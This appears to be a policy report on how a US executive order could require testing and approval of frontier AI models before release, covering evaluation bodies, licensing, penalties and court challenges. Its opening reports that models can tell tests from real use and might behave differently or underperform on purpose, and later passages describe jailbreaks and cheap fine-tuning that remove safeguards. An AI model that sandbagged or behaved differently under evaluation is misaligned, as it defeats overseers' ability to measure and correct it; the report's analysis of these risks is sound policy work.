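Models can often distinguish tests from real use. In a 2025 experiment, Needham and colleagues showed models a thousand transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans. This doesn't prove that models behave differently in tests, but one that did might refuse harmful requests that it would accept elsewhere, or do badly at a task on purpose. Testers would find it harder to detect a model understating its hacking ability than one overstating it, because a model can't fake a working exploit.

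Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Cybench is a set of problems from hacking competitions, published in 2024. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved about 36% of the problems in February 2025, with ten attempts at each, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% seven months later. The company's best models of 2026 solve nearly all of them. Once every new model scores close to 100%, the test cannot distinguish a model that is a competent hacker from one that could bring down a power grid. An order that tied its threshold to a named benchmark could be out of date within a year.

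Finally, a capability score doesn't measure a model's safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, so they would have had the same hacking score with their safeguards removed. The dispute in June was mostly about whether Fable's safeguards would hold. An order that restricts release based on capability alone would treat both versions alike and give developers no reason to build better safeguards. If an order relies on safeguards, whoever applies it has to judge how long they will last, which is harder to measure than capability.

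### What NIST and CAISI can do

Neither NIST nor its testing unit, CAISI, regulates anyone. If CAISI found that a model could design a biological weapon, the unit could tell the developer and the rest of the government but could not forbid the model's release.

An executive order can't give CAISI that power, but it can direct an agency to use CAISI's findings when exercising power the agency already has. For example, the president could direct BIS to ask for a CAISI evaluation before it sends an is-informed letter about a model, and to send the letter only if the model exceeds a published threshold. BIS would still make the decision, under export-control law and within its limits. Something like this may have happened informally in June, since the head of BIS referred Congress to CAISI for questions about the government's evaluation. With a written rule, Anthropic would have known about the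 test in advance.

CAISI has published a few detailed evaluations. In December 2024, its predecessor and Britain's institute reported on OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. The model solved 45% of 40 hacking problems, while the best older model in the comparison solved 35%.

A larger study in September 2025 compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, and the American models with 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were also twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. These results are useful to anyone choosing a model, but the study could not have stopped a release, because the DeepSeek models were already public. Most had open weights that CAISI could download without permission.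 The study also suited the administration because it made Chinese rivals look bad.

CAISI's tests of unreleased American models are mostly private. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026), CAISI uses classified environments to test models from the companies that signed agreements in May. It does not seem to have published its results on Fable 5's safeguards. So the public can judge CAISI's methods from its work on o1 and DeepSeek but knows little about the cases where a release was at stake.

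Money limits how much CAISI can do. For 2024, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million to set up the institute. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so that sum would pay for ten of them and leave nothing for computers. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, an October 2026 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, describes CAISI's budget as very limited and expresses doubt that CAISI could evaluate enough models within the 30 days in Trump's order. The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have for building the benchmark.

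Thomas would split CAISI in two. The staff who test unreleased models would move to a new regulator elsewhere in the Commerce Department, and those who write standards and study foreign models would stay at NIST. This would protect NIST's reputation as a neutral adviser, since companies may be less frank with an institute that can punish them. But it would divide a small group of experts, and the regulator would need a statute.

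### The NSA's secret benchmark

Under Trump's order, the NSA director decides which models are covered and also helps set the benchmark. CAISI has no formal role, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects it to matter in practice because so much of the government's expertise is there. CSIS points out that the order also gives a specific role to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, which brings a political adviser into what looks like a technical judgement.

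The NSA has advantages in testing models. Its staff break into networks as part of their job, so they know which of a model's skills would make a difference to a capable attacker. They can also test a model against methods that the government could never give to a civilian agency or a company.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret too. If the NSA published them, developers could train their models on the answers, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would no longer show what the models can do. Foreign intelligence services would also learn which attacks worry American defenders. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that some of the secrecy may be unavoidable.

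But the government has kept much more than the questions secret. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that officials could widen or narrow the set of covered models without telling anyone. A developer can't tell whether the NSA has applied the same standard to its competitors. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a mistake might delay a harmless model by a month or allow a dangerous one to be released without a review.

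The government could keep the test questions secret but publish the skills it tests, the number of tasks, the score at which the framework covers a model, the likely error in that score and the names of the models that have reached it. Examination boards similarly publish a syllabus and a pass mark but keep the paper secret until the exam. A foreign spy would learn little that he couldn't already guess, and developers would learn what to expect. In mid-October, outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

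### Private and international standards

Private bodies write most technical standards in the United States. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) coordinates them and represents the country in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), ANSI told its members that the June order's benchmarking process was particularly relevant to them. But the order gives private standards bodies no role in that process, and requires officials only to consult NIST.

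ISO's main AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage AI, for instance by assigning responsibility, assessing risks and keeping records. An outside auditor can certify that a company does these things. Certification doesn't involve testing whether the company's latest model can hack a hospital, and a well-run company could still build a very dangerous model.

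ISO also works slowly, because experts from many countries have to agree. A standard usually takes about three years, so one begun the day Biden signed his order would have appeared around October 2026. By then, every leading model could probably have passed its tests.

Standards of this kind are more useful for things that change slowly. ISO/IEC 17025, for example, sets requirements for the competence of testing laboratories, and a government could start from it when deciding which private firms may evaluate models. Like other ISO standards, it is binding only if a statute, regulation or contract requires it. An executive order could tell agencies to put that requirement in their contracts.

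### The draft order for an industry regulator

In the summer of 2026 the administration considered letting the industry decide which models are too dangerous. In April, Thomas had proposed an AI body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Google proposed a similar body for AI in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version on 14 July.

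Under Google's plan, as the Council on Foreign Relations describes it, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Companies would join voluntarily at first. Once the process had been shown to work, models would have to pass it before they could be deployed in the United States.

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal's version of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the proposal would let banks and AI companies set safety standards together. The banks wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking, and the AI companies wanted more predictable treatment than Fable 5 had received.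 Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both praised Hassabis's plan.

Officials then drafted an executive order. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, citing two people who had seen a draft, reported that it called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models. The order had stalled by 28 August, as *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) also noted.

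It is unclear what stopped the draft, but one of several obstacles was David Sacks, who still advised the president. When Moonshot AI released its powerful Kimi K3 model in July, Sacks said America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. Tech Policy Press had reported in May that he feared voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory, and Google's plan would have made them mandatory.

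The SEC was also an odd choice. It has long supervised bodies like FINRA, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge tests for cyber or biological weapons.

A bigger obstacle is that an executive order can't create a true equivalent of FINRA. Brokers have to belong to FINRA because Congress requires it by law. Without a similar law, an AI developer could stay out. Thomas suggests that the president could start with a weaker body, by using the Defense Production Act to approve a voluntary agreement among developers and telling agencies to buy only from companies that follow the resulting standards. The body could begin work quickly, but it would have no leverage over a company that needed neither government contracts nor its competitors' goodwill.

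Even a statute might not be enough. Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that the Constitution is an obstacle to such a regulator. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that courts allow private bodies to help regulate only if public officials keep the final say, but the more closely officials supervise the body, the more it acquires the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

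Supporters think the speed is worth some legal difficulty. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves much faster than federal rulemaking. Thomas adds that Congress won't pay civil servants a million dollars a year, whereas an industry-funded body could. Independent members would outnumber industry members on his proposed board, as they do on FINRA's, by 12 to 10. Funding would come from a charge on companies that sell computing power, so no single AI developer could threaten to withdraw it.

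The Council on Foreign Relations is less confident about industry money. It compares such funding to that of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It would let developers pay for shared testing equipment but not fund the people who define what "safe" means. That seems sensible, because a developer could gain much more from an easier threshold than from better equipment.

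The administration's public position had moved away from regulation by the end of September. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group in Washington, accepts the June order's basic design but wants published rules for choosing the "trusted partners" who get models early, and outside assessors to run the tests.

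The assessors would come from federally funded research and development centres. Universities, other nonprofits or companies run these centres for the government, and each centre has a long-term link to one agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* counts 42 of them. The memo names four with cybersecurity experience, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money.

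A developer would give the centre access to its model, and the centre would run the NSA's tests on isolated computers. It would keep full records and report whether the model exceeded the threshold, fell short of it or gave an unclear result. The NSA director would then decide. Federal agencies already buy cloud services in a similar way under a programme called FedRAMP. Independent assessors write a security report, and an official decides whether to accept the risk.

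| | Trump's June order | Federation of American Scientists | Thomas's industry body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes the test | NSA, Treasury and CISA | The same agencies | The body's technical staff, with government approval |
| Runs the test | Federal agencies | A research centre | The body's enforcement staff |
| Makes the decision | NSA director | NSA director | The body, with appeals to its supervisor and the courts |
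| Can a developer refuse? | Yes | Yes | No, once Congress requires membership |

The memo estimates that this would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, for 15 to 30 evaluations annually. After the first year, each evaluation would cost about $0.7 million to $3.3 million. The system would need 38 to 58 people working full time. The memo calls these figures very rough because the Defense Department doesn't publish how it divides its staff among the centres.

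The extra step would take time, according to the memo. The Defense Department would have to issue a new task order for each model. If the paperwork took ten days of a 30-day review, the testers would lose a third of their time. Officials could reduce the delay by signing a standing agreement with each centre before the first model arrived.

Government auditors have also criticised these centres for weak oversight, contracts without competition and repeated expansion beyond their original purpose. According to the memo, these are problems of management and cost that don't make the centres worse at testing. That is fair as far as quality goes, but oversight matters more than usual when the work is classified.

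The independence of the memo's four centres is a harder problem, because the Defense Department funds them and the NSA is part of that department. They would have no reason to please OpenAI, but they might hesitate to tell a major customer that its benchmark was bad. They would also apply the NSA's threshold as given. They could catch a scoring mistake, but if the NSA had set the threshold far too high, they would correctly report every time that the model fell short of it.

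CAISI would seem a more natural choice, since it already tests these models. The memo rejects it because it has too little money and isn't a national security agency. The first reason is convincing, though $20–50 million a year would do much to solve the problem. The second is weaker, since CAISI already tests models in classified environments. An earlier proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would have given the Commerce Department its own research centre, which could hire from the same pool as industry. That would make the testers somewhat more independent of the NSA, but the government would have to build the centre first.

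The proposal on trusted partners is easier to carry out and defend. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and the order doesn't specify who qualifies. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical in which the administration secretly gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and denies it to the Democrats. Nobody has reported anything like this, but no published rule would prevent it.

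The memo would have NIST publish criteria after taking public comments. A partner would need a specific role in protecting critical infrastructure, enough security to protect its access to the model, a public benefit in proportion to its commercial gain, and logs of how it used the model. A company that does business with the developer could still qualify, but could not be chosen for that reason. Neither party committee would likely qualify. The memo puts the cost at $2.5 million, plus less than $1 million a year to keep the criteria up to date.

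CISA has already had trouble because it lacked such rules. In 2021 it set up a group to share information about cyber threats with private companies, and the first members were mostly big cloud and security firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It never published clear criteria for joining, and its advisory committee later told it to explain how other companies could get in. Rural hospitals and small utilities, which the June order is explicitly meant to help, would have the same difficulty getting in if the government and the developers chose partners mainly from companies they already knew.

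## How would a binding order work, from notice to penalty?

No president has yet required developers to get approval before releasing a model, so the order described here is hypothetical, based on real precedents and proposals. It relies on the Defense Production Act (DPA), if Congress keeps it in force, to require notice and test results, and on the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) to refuse a licence. ECRA covers only releases that reach foreign persons, but the developer in this example does not check its users' nationality, so refusing a licence would stop its general release.

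### An illustrative order, step by step

The president first makes a written finding that certain models pose a serious risk. The illustrative order copies the steps for this from section 3252, a law on military purchasing. Under that law, before the Defense Secretary can exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk, he must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify committees of Congress.

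The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes the decisions, because it already administers ECRA, and CAISI runs the tests. The State, Defense and Energy departments also take part in the decisions. Bill Clinton's 1995 Executive Order 12981 gives those departments 30 days to comment on an export licence application, which must be decided or sent to the president within 90 days. The order is a useful precedent for the whole scheme because it set the timetable for a licensing system that got its legal force from elsewhere.

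Under the illustrative order, a developer must notify BIS 45 days before anyone outside the company gets the model. Companies planning a large merger must also notify the government, and they usually wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead if officials have done nothing. A drug company, by contrast, has to wait until the Food and Drug Administration approves its product. The order likewise makes developers wait for approval, because otherwise an understaffed office could let a dangerous model through by missing a deadline. The drawback is that slow officials can hold up a harmless model.

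Testing takes up to 30 days, the same period as in Trump's voluntary framework. BIS can extend it once, by 30 days, if the results are unclear. The committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies similarly has 45 days for a first review and 45 more for an investigation.

To pass, a model with its safeguards switched on must not give an attacker substantially more help than products already on the market. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks uses a similar comparison with existing tools. Under this standard, each approval can raise the amount of help allowed for the next model, and ten small increases could add up to a large one. To limit this, BIS fixes the comparison at the start of each year.

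BIS can approve a release, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, as it often does with export licences. For example, it might limit a model to named customers, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did on 26 June when he restored access to Mythos 5 for about a hundred organisations.

Under existing export rules, a company can appeal a BIS decision within 45 days, but the appeal goes to the Under Secretary who runs BIS. The illustrative order sends appeals to a committee from the four departments, which has 14 days to decide. Clinton's order also uses such committees, but only to settle disagreements between departments.

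After a release, BIS can suspend its approval immediately by letter. The suspension lasts 14 days, and BIS has to give its reasons within two days and hear the company within seven. The letter is modeled on BIS's private "is-informed" letter, which Just Security describes as often a precursor to broader public restrictions. The hearing is modeled on drug law, which lets the Health Secretary immediately suspend a drug that is an imminent hazard but entitles the maker to a prompt hearing afterwards. A Health Secretary used that power in 1977 to suspend phenformin, a diabetes drug.

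The approval requirement expires after a year unless BIS publishes new evidence for renewing it. BIS already has a category of temporary export controls with an initial one-year term, which it applied in January 2020 to software that trains neural networks to interpret satellite images.

### One model, two outcomes

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, wants to release its model Osprey on 15 April 2027. CAISI tries 40 times to take over a simulated bank network using the best model already on sale, and succeeds twice. It then tries 40 times using Osprey with its safeguards on. In the first scenario, it succeeds three times, which is too small a difference to mean anything. In the second, the testers find a way past the safeguards and succeed 17 times.

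| Date in 2027 | Osprey passes | Osprey fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | Larkfield notifies BIS | Larkfield notifies BIS |
| 8 March | CAISI starts testing | CAISI starts testing |
| 7 April | CAISI reports 3 successes in 40 | CAISI reports 17 successes in 40 |
| 14 April | BIS approves general release | BIS refuses general release but allows access for 60 named defenders |
| 15 April | Osprey goes on sale | The 60 defenders get access |
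| 21 April | | Larkfield appeals |
| 5 May | | The committee upholds the refusal |
| 17 May | | Larkfield submits new safeguards |
| 1 June | | CAISI finds that they hold |
| 4 June | | BIS approves general release |
| 7 June | | Osprey goes on sale, 53 days late |

BIS can still suspend Osprey's approval after the model passes. On 20 July a researcher publishes a jailbreak that works on the approved version, and BIS suspends the approval the next day. It sends its reasons by 23 July and gives Larkfield a hearing on 28 July. The company shows that a new filter blocks the technique, and BIS lifts the suspension on 30 July. Customers lose access for nine days, compared with more than two weeks in June 2026.

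### Fines and prison

Suppose Osprey fails and Larkfield releases it to everyone on 15 April anyway. The table gives the maximum penalties for one violation of each statute the government might use. The civil amounts date from January 2025 and appear to still apply.

| Statute | Civil penalty | Criminal penalty for a wilful violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECRA | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $1 million and 20 years in prison |
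| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| DPA | None | $10,000 and one year in prison |

General sentencing law can raise the DPA fine to $200,000 for a company, or to twice what the company gained from the offense, but prosecutors first have to win a criminal case. If the order relied on the DPA alone, a frontier developer might treat the penalty for not reporting as a small business expense.

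ECRA's maximum civil penalty rises with the value of the sale. If a German bank signed a $20 million contract for Osprey, BIS could fine Larkfield up to $40 million. If the early release brought in an extra $4 million a day from foreign customers, Larkfield would gain $212 million over the 53 days before the lawful release date. The maximum fine for the bank's contract would equal ten days of that extra revenue. If BIS charged every foreign sale and imposed the maximum each time, the fines would total $424 million, and the early release would lose money.

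BIS seldom gets the maximum penalty. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of drives to the Chinese company Huawei without licences. That was 27% of the sales, although BIS said it was more than double the profit. At the same rate Larkfield would pay about $58 million. If running Osprey cost half the extra revenue, the company would still be $48 million ahead and would have gained seven weeks on its rivals.

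Prison is harder to treat as a business expense than a fine. An executive who had read the refusal letter and ordered the release anyway would have trouble arguing that the violation was accidental. BIS can also bar a company from taking part in exports. In April 2018 such an order cut the Chinese company ZTE off from American parts, and within weeks ZTE halted its main operations. An AI company with foreign customers and engineers could hardly function under a similar order.

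### Federal contracts as pressure

The government can also stop buying from a developer. After giving notice and a chance to respond, it can debar a company from new federal contracts, usually for no more than three years. Officials can act faster by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which two statutes allow. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Section 3252 protects sensitive military systems, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 applies across federal purchasing.

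In 2026 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, used both statutes against Anthropic because it wanted fewer limits on a model. That is the opposite of the illustrative order's aim, but the dispute is the best evidence so far of how much pressure the government, as a customer, can put on an AI developer.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to accept a clause letting the military use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had not foreseen what AI could do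 in mass surveillance.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the DPA to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

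Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation and banning every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even activity unrelated to defence.

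Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Congress sends challenges under the 2018 act straight to the appeals court in Washington.

### Two courts, two answers

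In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in late March while the case continued. The administration appealed, according to Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Lin's final ruling on 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), favored Anthropic on almost every claim.

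Section 3252 covers adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a military system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was one. Once the department is running a copy of Claude, the company cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's lawyers instead cited a loss of trust, which they linked to Anthropic's criticism of the department in the press. Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing.

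She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. Section 3252 lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from certain military systems, but not decide, for example, which chatbot the accountants at an army boot maker may use. The government's record also contained no evidence that officials had considered milder measures, although the statute required them to.

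Lin rejected one of Anthropic's arguments, that Trump had no power at all to tell agencies to stop using Claude. She found that the company had not shown he had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority, and added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

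Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the government did not have to show bad motives. Anthropic had argued, as in California, that it could not interfere with a model already in use. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the military can't use the same version indefinitely.

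The majority also found that Anthropic had lost the business because it refused a contract term, not because it had argued for AI regulation. It accepted that the department could act first and hear the company afterwards when speed mattered, though Lin had seen no urgency.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as something deceptive, like "sabotage", another of the act's verbs. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that, on the majority's reading, any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

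Both rulings can stand because the statutes define the risk differently. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252. Anthropic therefore remains excluded from the department's supply chain under the 2018 act, but the other designation and Hegseth's wider ban are void unless the government wins its appeal.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying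 on a dictionary when Congress's record pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have decided by early December whether to rehear the case.

A president could try to use the same label to stop a release. He could tell agencies to put a clause in every AI contract requiring BIS approval before any public launch, and to exclude developers that refuse the clause. If the September ruling survives, officials would not have to show that a developer meant harm. But the 2018 act concerns tampering with a product that the government uses, and if Larkfield sold Osprey to the public without approval, the army's copy of an older model would still work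 as before. An ordinary refusal to buy would be easier to defend, though it would put less pressure on the company.

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, mostly because of their effect on other customers, and the government offered no evidence against that. Anthropic still kept its two restrictions. Government lawyers pointed out that the company's valuation had risen, although Lin's injunction was protecting it at the time. A smaller developer that relied on federal contracts might have given in before the deadline.

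### Duties on cloud and chip suppliers

The government can also target the hardware a model runs on. Few companies rent out enough computing power to serve a frontier model to the public, and fewer make the chips. Export rules already forbid anyone to store, finance or service an item if they know a violation involving it has occurred. If Osprey ran on rented servers, BIS could send the cloud company a copy of its refusal. The cloud company would then face penalties if it kept the model online.

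An order might also require suppliers to report large customers or track where chips go. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades such measures by how close they are to working. Officials would need no new technology to track chip shipments, inspect data centres or test models. Placing auditors inside AI companies would take significant effort to set up. Chips that report their own location got the lowest grade, meaning no working prototype existed.

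Until then, shipment records depend on paperwork that can be falsified. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping documents to hide their destinations. The Justice Department broke up the network only after the chips had moved.

### What enforcement cannot reach

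The order could do little if Larkfield published Osprey's weights. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in a little over two hours, so officials would have only a few hours to act before copies spread. They might not be able to punish Larkfield either, because export rules generally exempt published technology.

Safeguards offer little protection once a model's weights are public. Gomes cites Britain's AI Security Institute as finding that a few dozen training examples can remove them within minutes. He adds that customers can do something similar to closed models that the developer lets them retrain. In one experiment, ten examples and less than 20 cents were enough to undo an older OpenAI model's safety training through the company's own service. Gomes correctly concludes that restricting open weights deals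 with only part of the problem. But a company that hosts its own model can screen the training examples or withdraw the service, neither of which it can do for a copy on someone else's computer.

An order would also have little power over foreign developers. The president could try to keep a Chinese company's paid service out of the American market, but he couldn't stop the company from building the model or publishing it. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 despite American restrictions on the chips it could buy. If an equivalent of Osprey were already free to download from abroad, refusing Larkfield a licence would protect very few people, and the company would lose its foreign sales.

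Larkfield could also use Osprey internally for a year, to write software and design the next model, without notifying anyone. The rule on deemed exports could cover some internal use, but a company could avoid it by keeping its foreign engineers off the project. To cover internal use properly, the order would have to require a report when training ends, whatever the company plans to do with the model.

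Even that step depends on the developer admitting that it has trained a high-risk model. A large training run is hard to hide today because it uses a lot of electricity and thousands of chips. Officials might hear about it from a cloud supplier or an employee. They would find it harder to detect a company that spread the work over many clusters, each too small to attract attention.

### Are governments losing the ability to restrain AI?

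*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that these gaps will grow until no order could close them. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours halting the most dangerous development. He writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. A government can watch a few dozen giant data centres, but not every building with a rack of servers. He therefore thinks a government that wants to control a catastrophically dangerous model has to act before anyone trains it.

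He thinks waiting makes this harder. He cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. At the high end, it would take about 3 × 10^22, and far more groups could build it.

Deleting a dangerous model is not a reliable remedy, because developers save many copies on many machines during training, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Barnett admits that nobody can say where the point of no return lies, and he takes this as a reason to act early. He wants governments to require reports on capabilities and chip stocks, protect whistleblowers, fit new chips with location tracking and steer small buyers towards rented machines. He also suggests the option of placing permanent inspectors at AI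 companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

Governments may have several years to build such a system if the true rate is close to 3, but very little time if it is close to 60. Much of the argument also depends on the arrival of models that could cause a catastrophe or build successors that could, and people who doubt that such models are coming will see less reason to put inspectors in private companies. But the point about timing also applies to lesser dangers, such as a hacking model whose developer is about to publish the weights.

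Barnett's evidence also somewhat supports acting now. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all of the best chips. Gomes cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's large AI clusters. If chips and methods keep spreading, an American order could reach more of the industry in 2027 than in 2032.

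### Can restricting access make people less safe?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions can push people from places where someone might notice misuse to places where nobody will. If an American company may not serve a user in Brazil, that user can download an open model, rent one from a less careful provider, or find a way round the ban. A cloud provider can keep logs and close an account, but nobody keeps logs for a model on a laptop.

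His evidence shows that people do get round restrictions. Besides the smuggled chips, he cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. By that year the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and free programs let people run small ones at home.

None of this shows that restrictions increase the total danger. An employee who uses a banned chatbot to write a report doesn't threaten a power grid, and a small model on a laptop can't do what Mythos can. Smugglers pay more for their chips and risk prison, so the controls probably slowed them down. Gomes mostly shows that attackers who lost access to a supervised model would have alternatives. To support the stronger claim, he would need evidence that they went on to do as much harm with an unsupervised one.

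The argument is much stronger for defenders. A hospital that can't get Osprey won't buy it illegally, and it may leave its software unpatched while attackers use whatever they can find. An order that can only allow or forbid a release would repeat the mistake of June 2026, when defenders lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else. The power to approve a model for 60 named defenders is therefore as important as the power to refuse its release.

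Gomes would prefer governments to respond to open models by offering supervised alternatives, such as subsidised access through monitored cloud services, and by building controls into chips so that a model could spread widely while its most dangerous uses stayed visible. Barnett and colleagues gave chip-based controls on how people use computing power their lowest grade for readiness, so an order signed in 2027 could not rely on them. BIS could immediately make monitored cloud access a condition of a licence, but a foreign hospital would still need BIS to put it on the list.

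## Could the courts strike such an order down?

A court would probably uphold an order that only required developers to report on their models. An order that stopped a release would be much easier to challenge in court, and whether it survived would depend largely on who was going to receive the model. No court seems to have decided whether the government may keep an AI model off the market.

Larkfield, the fictional developer whose Osprey model BIS refused to approve, could sue. It could argue that the president had no power to issue the order, that the order goes beyond the statute it relies on, that the refusal censors speech, or that officials treated the company unfairly.

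### The steel seizure case

The leading case on presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court held, six to three, that President Truman could not take over the steel mills. Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion than on the main one. Jackson sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about them.

A president has the most power when Congress has authorised the action, because he can use Congress's powers as well as his own. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the result depends on the circumstances. His power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress, because he has only the powers the Constitution gives to him alone. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had set up other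 ways of handling strikes and, in 1947, had considered and rejected a power to seize plants.

Congress has authorized a duty to report, because section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) expressly allows the president to demand information. Section 705 does not mention compulsory testing, so such a requirement is probably in the "twilight zone", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the president authority.

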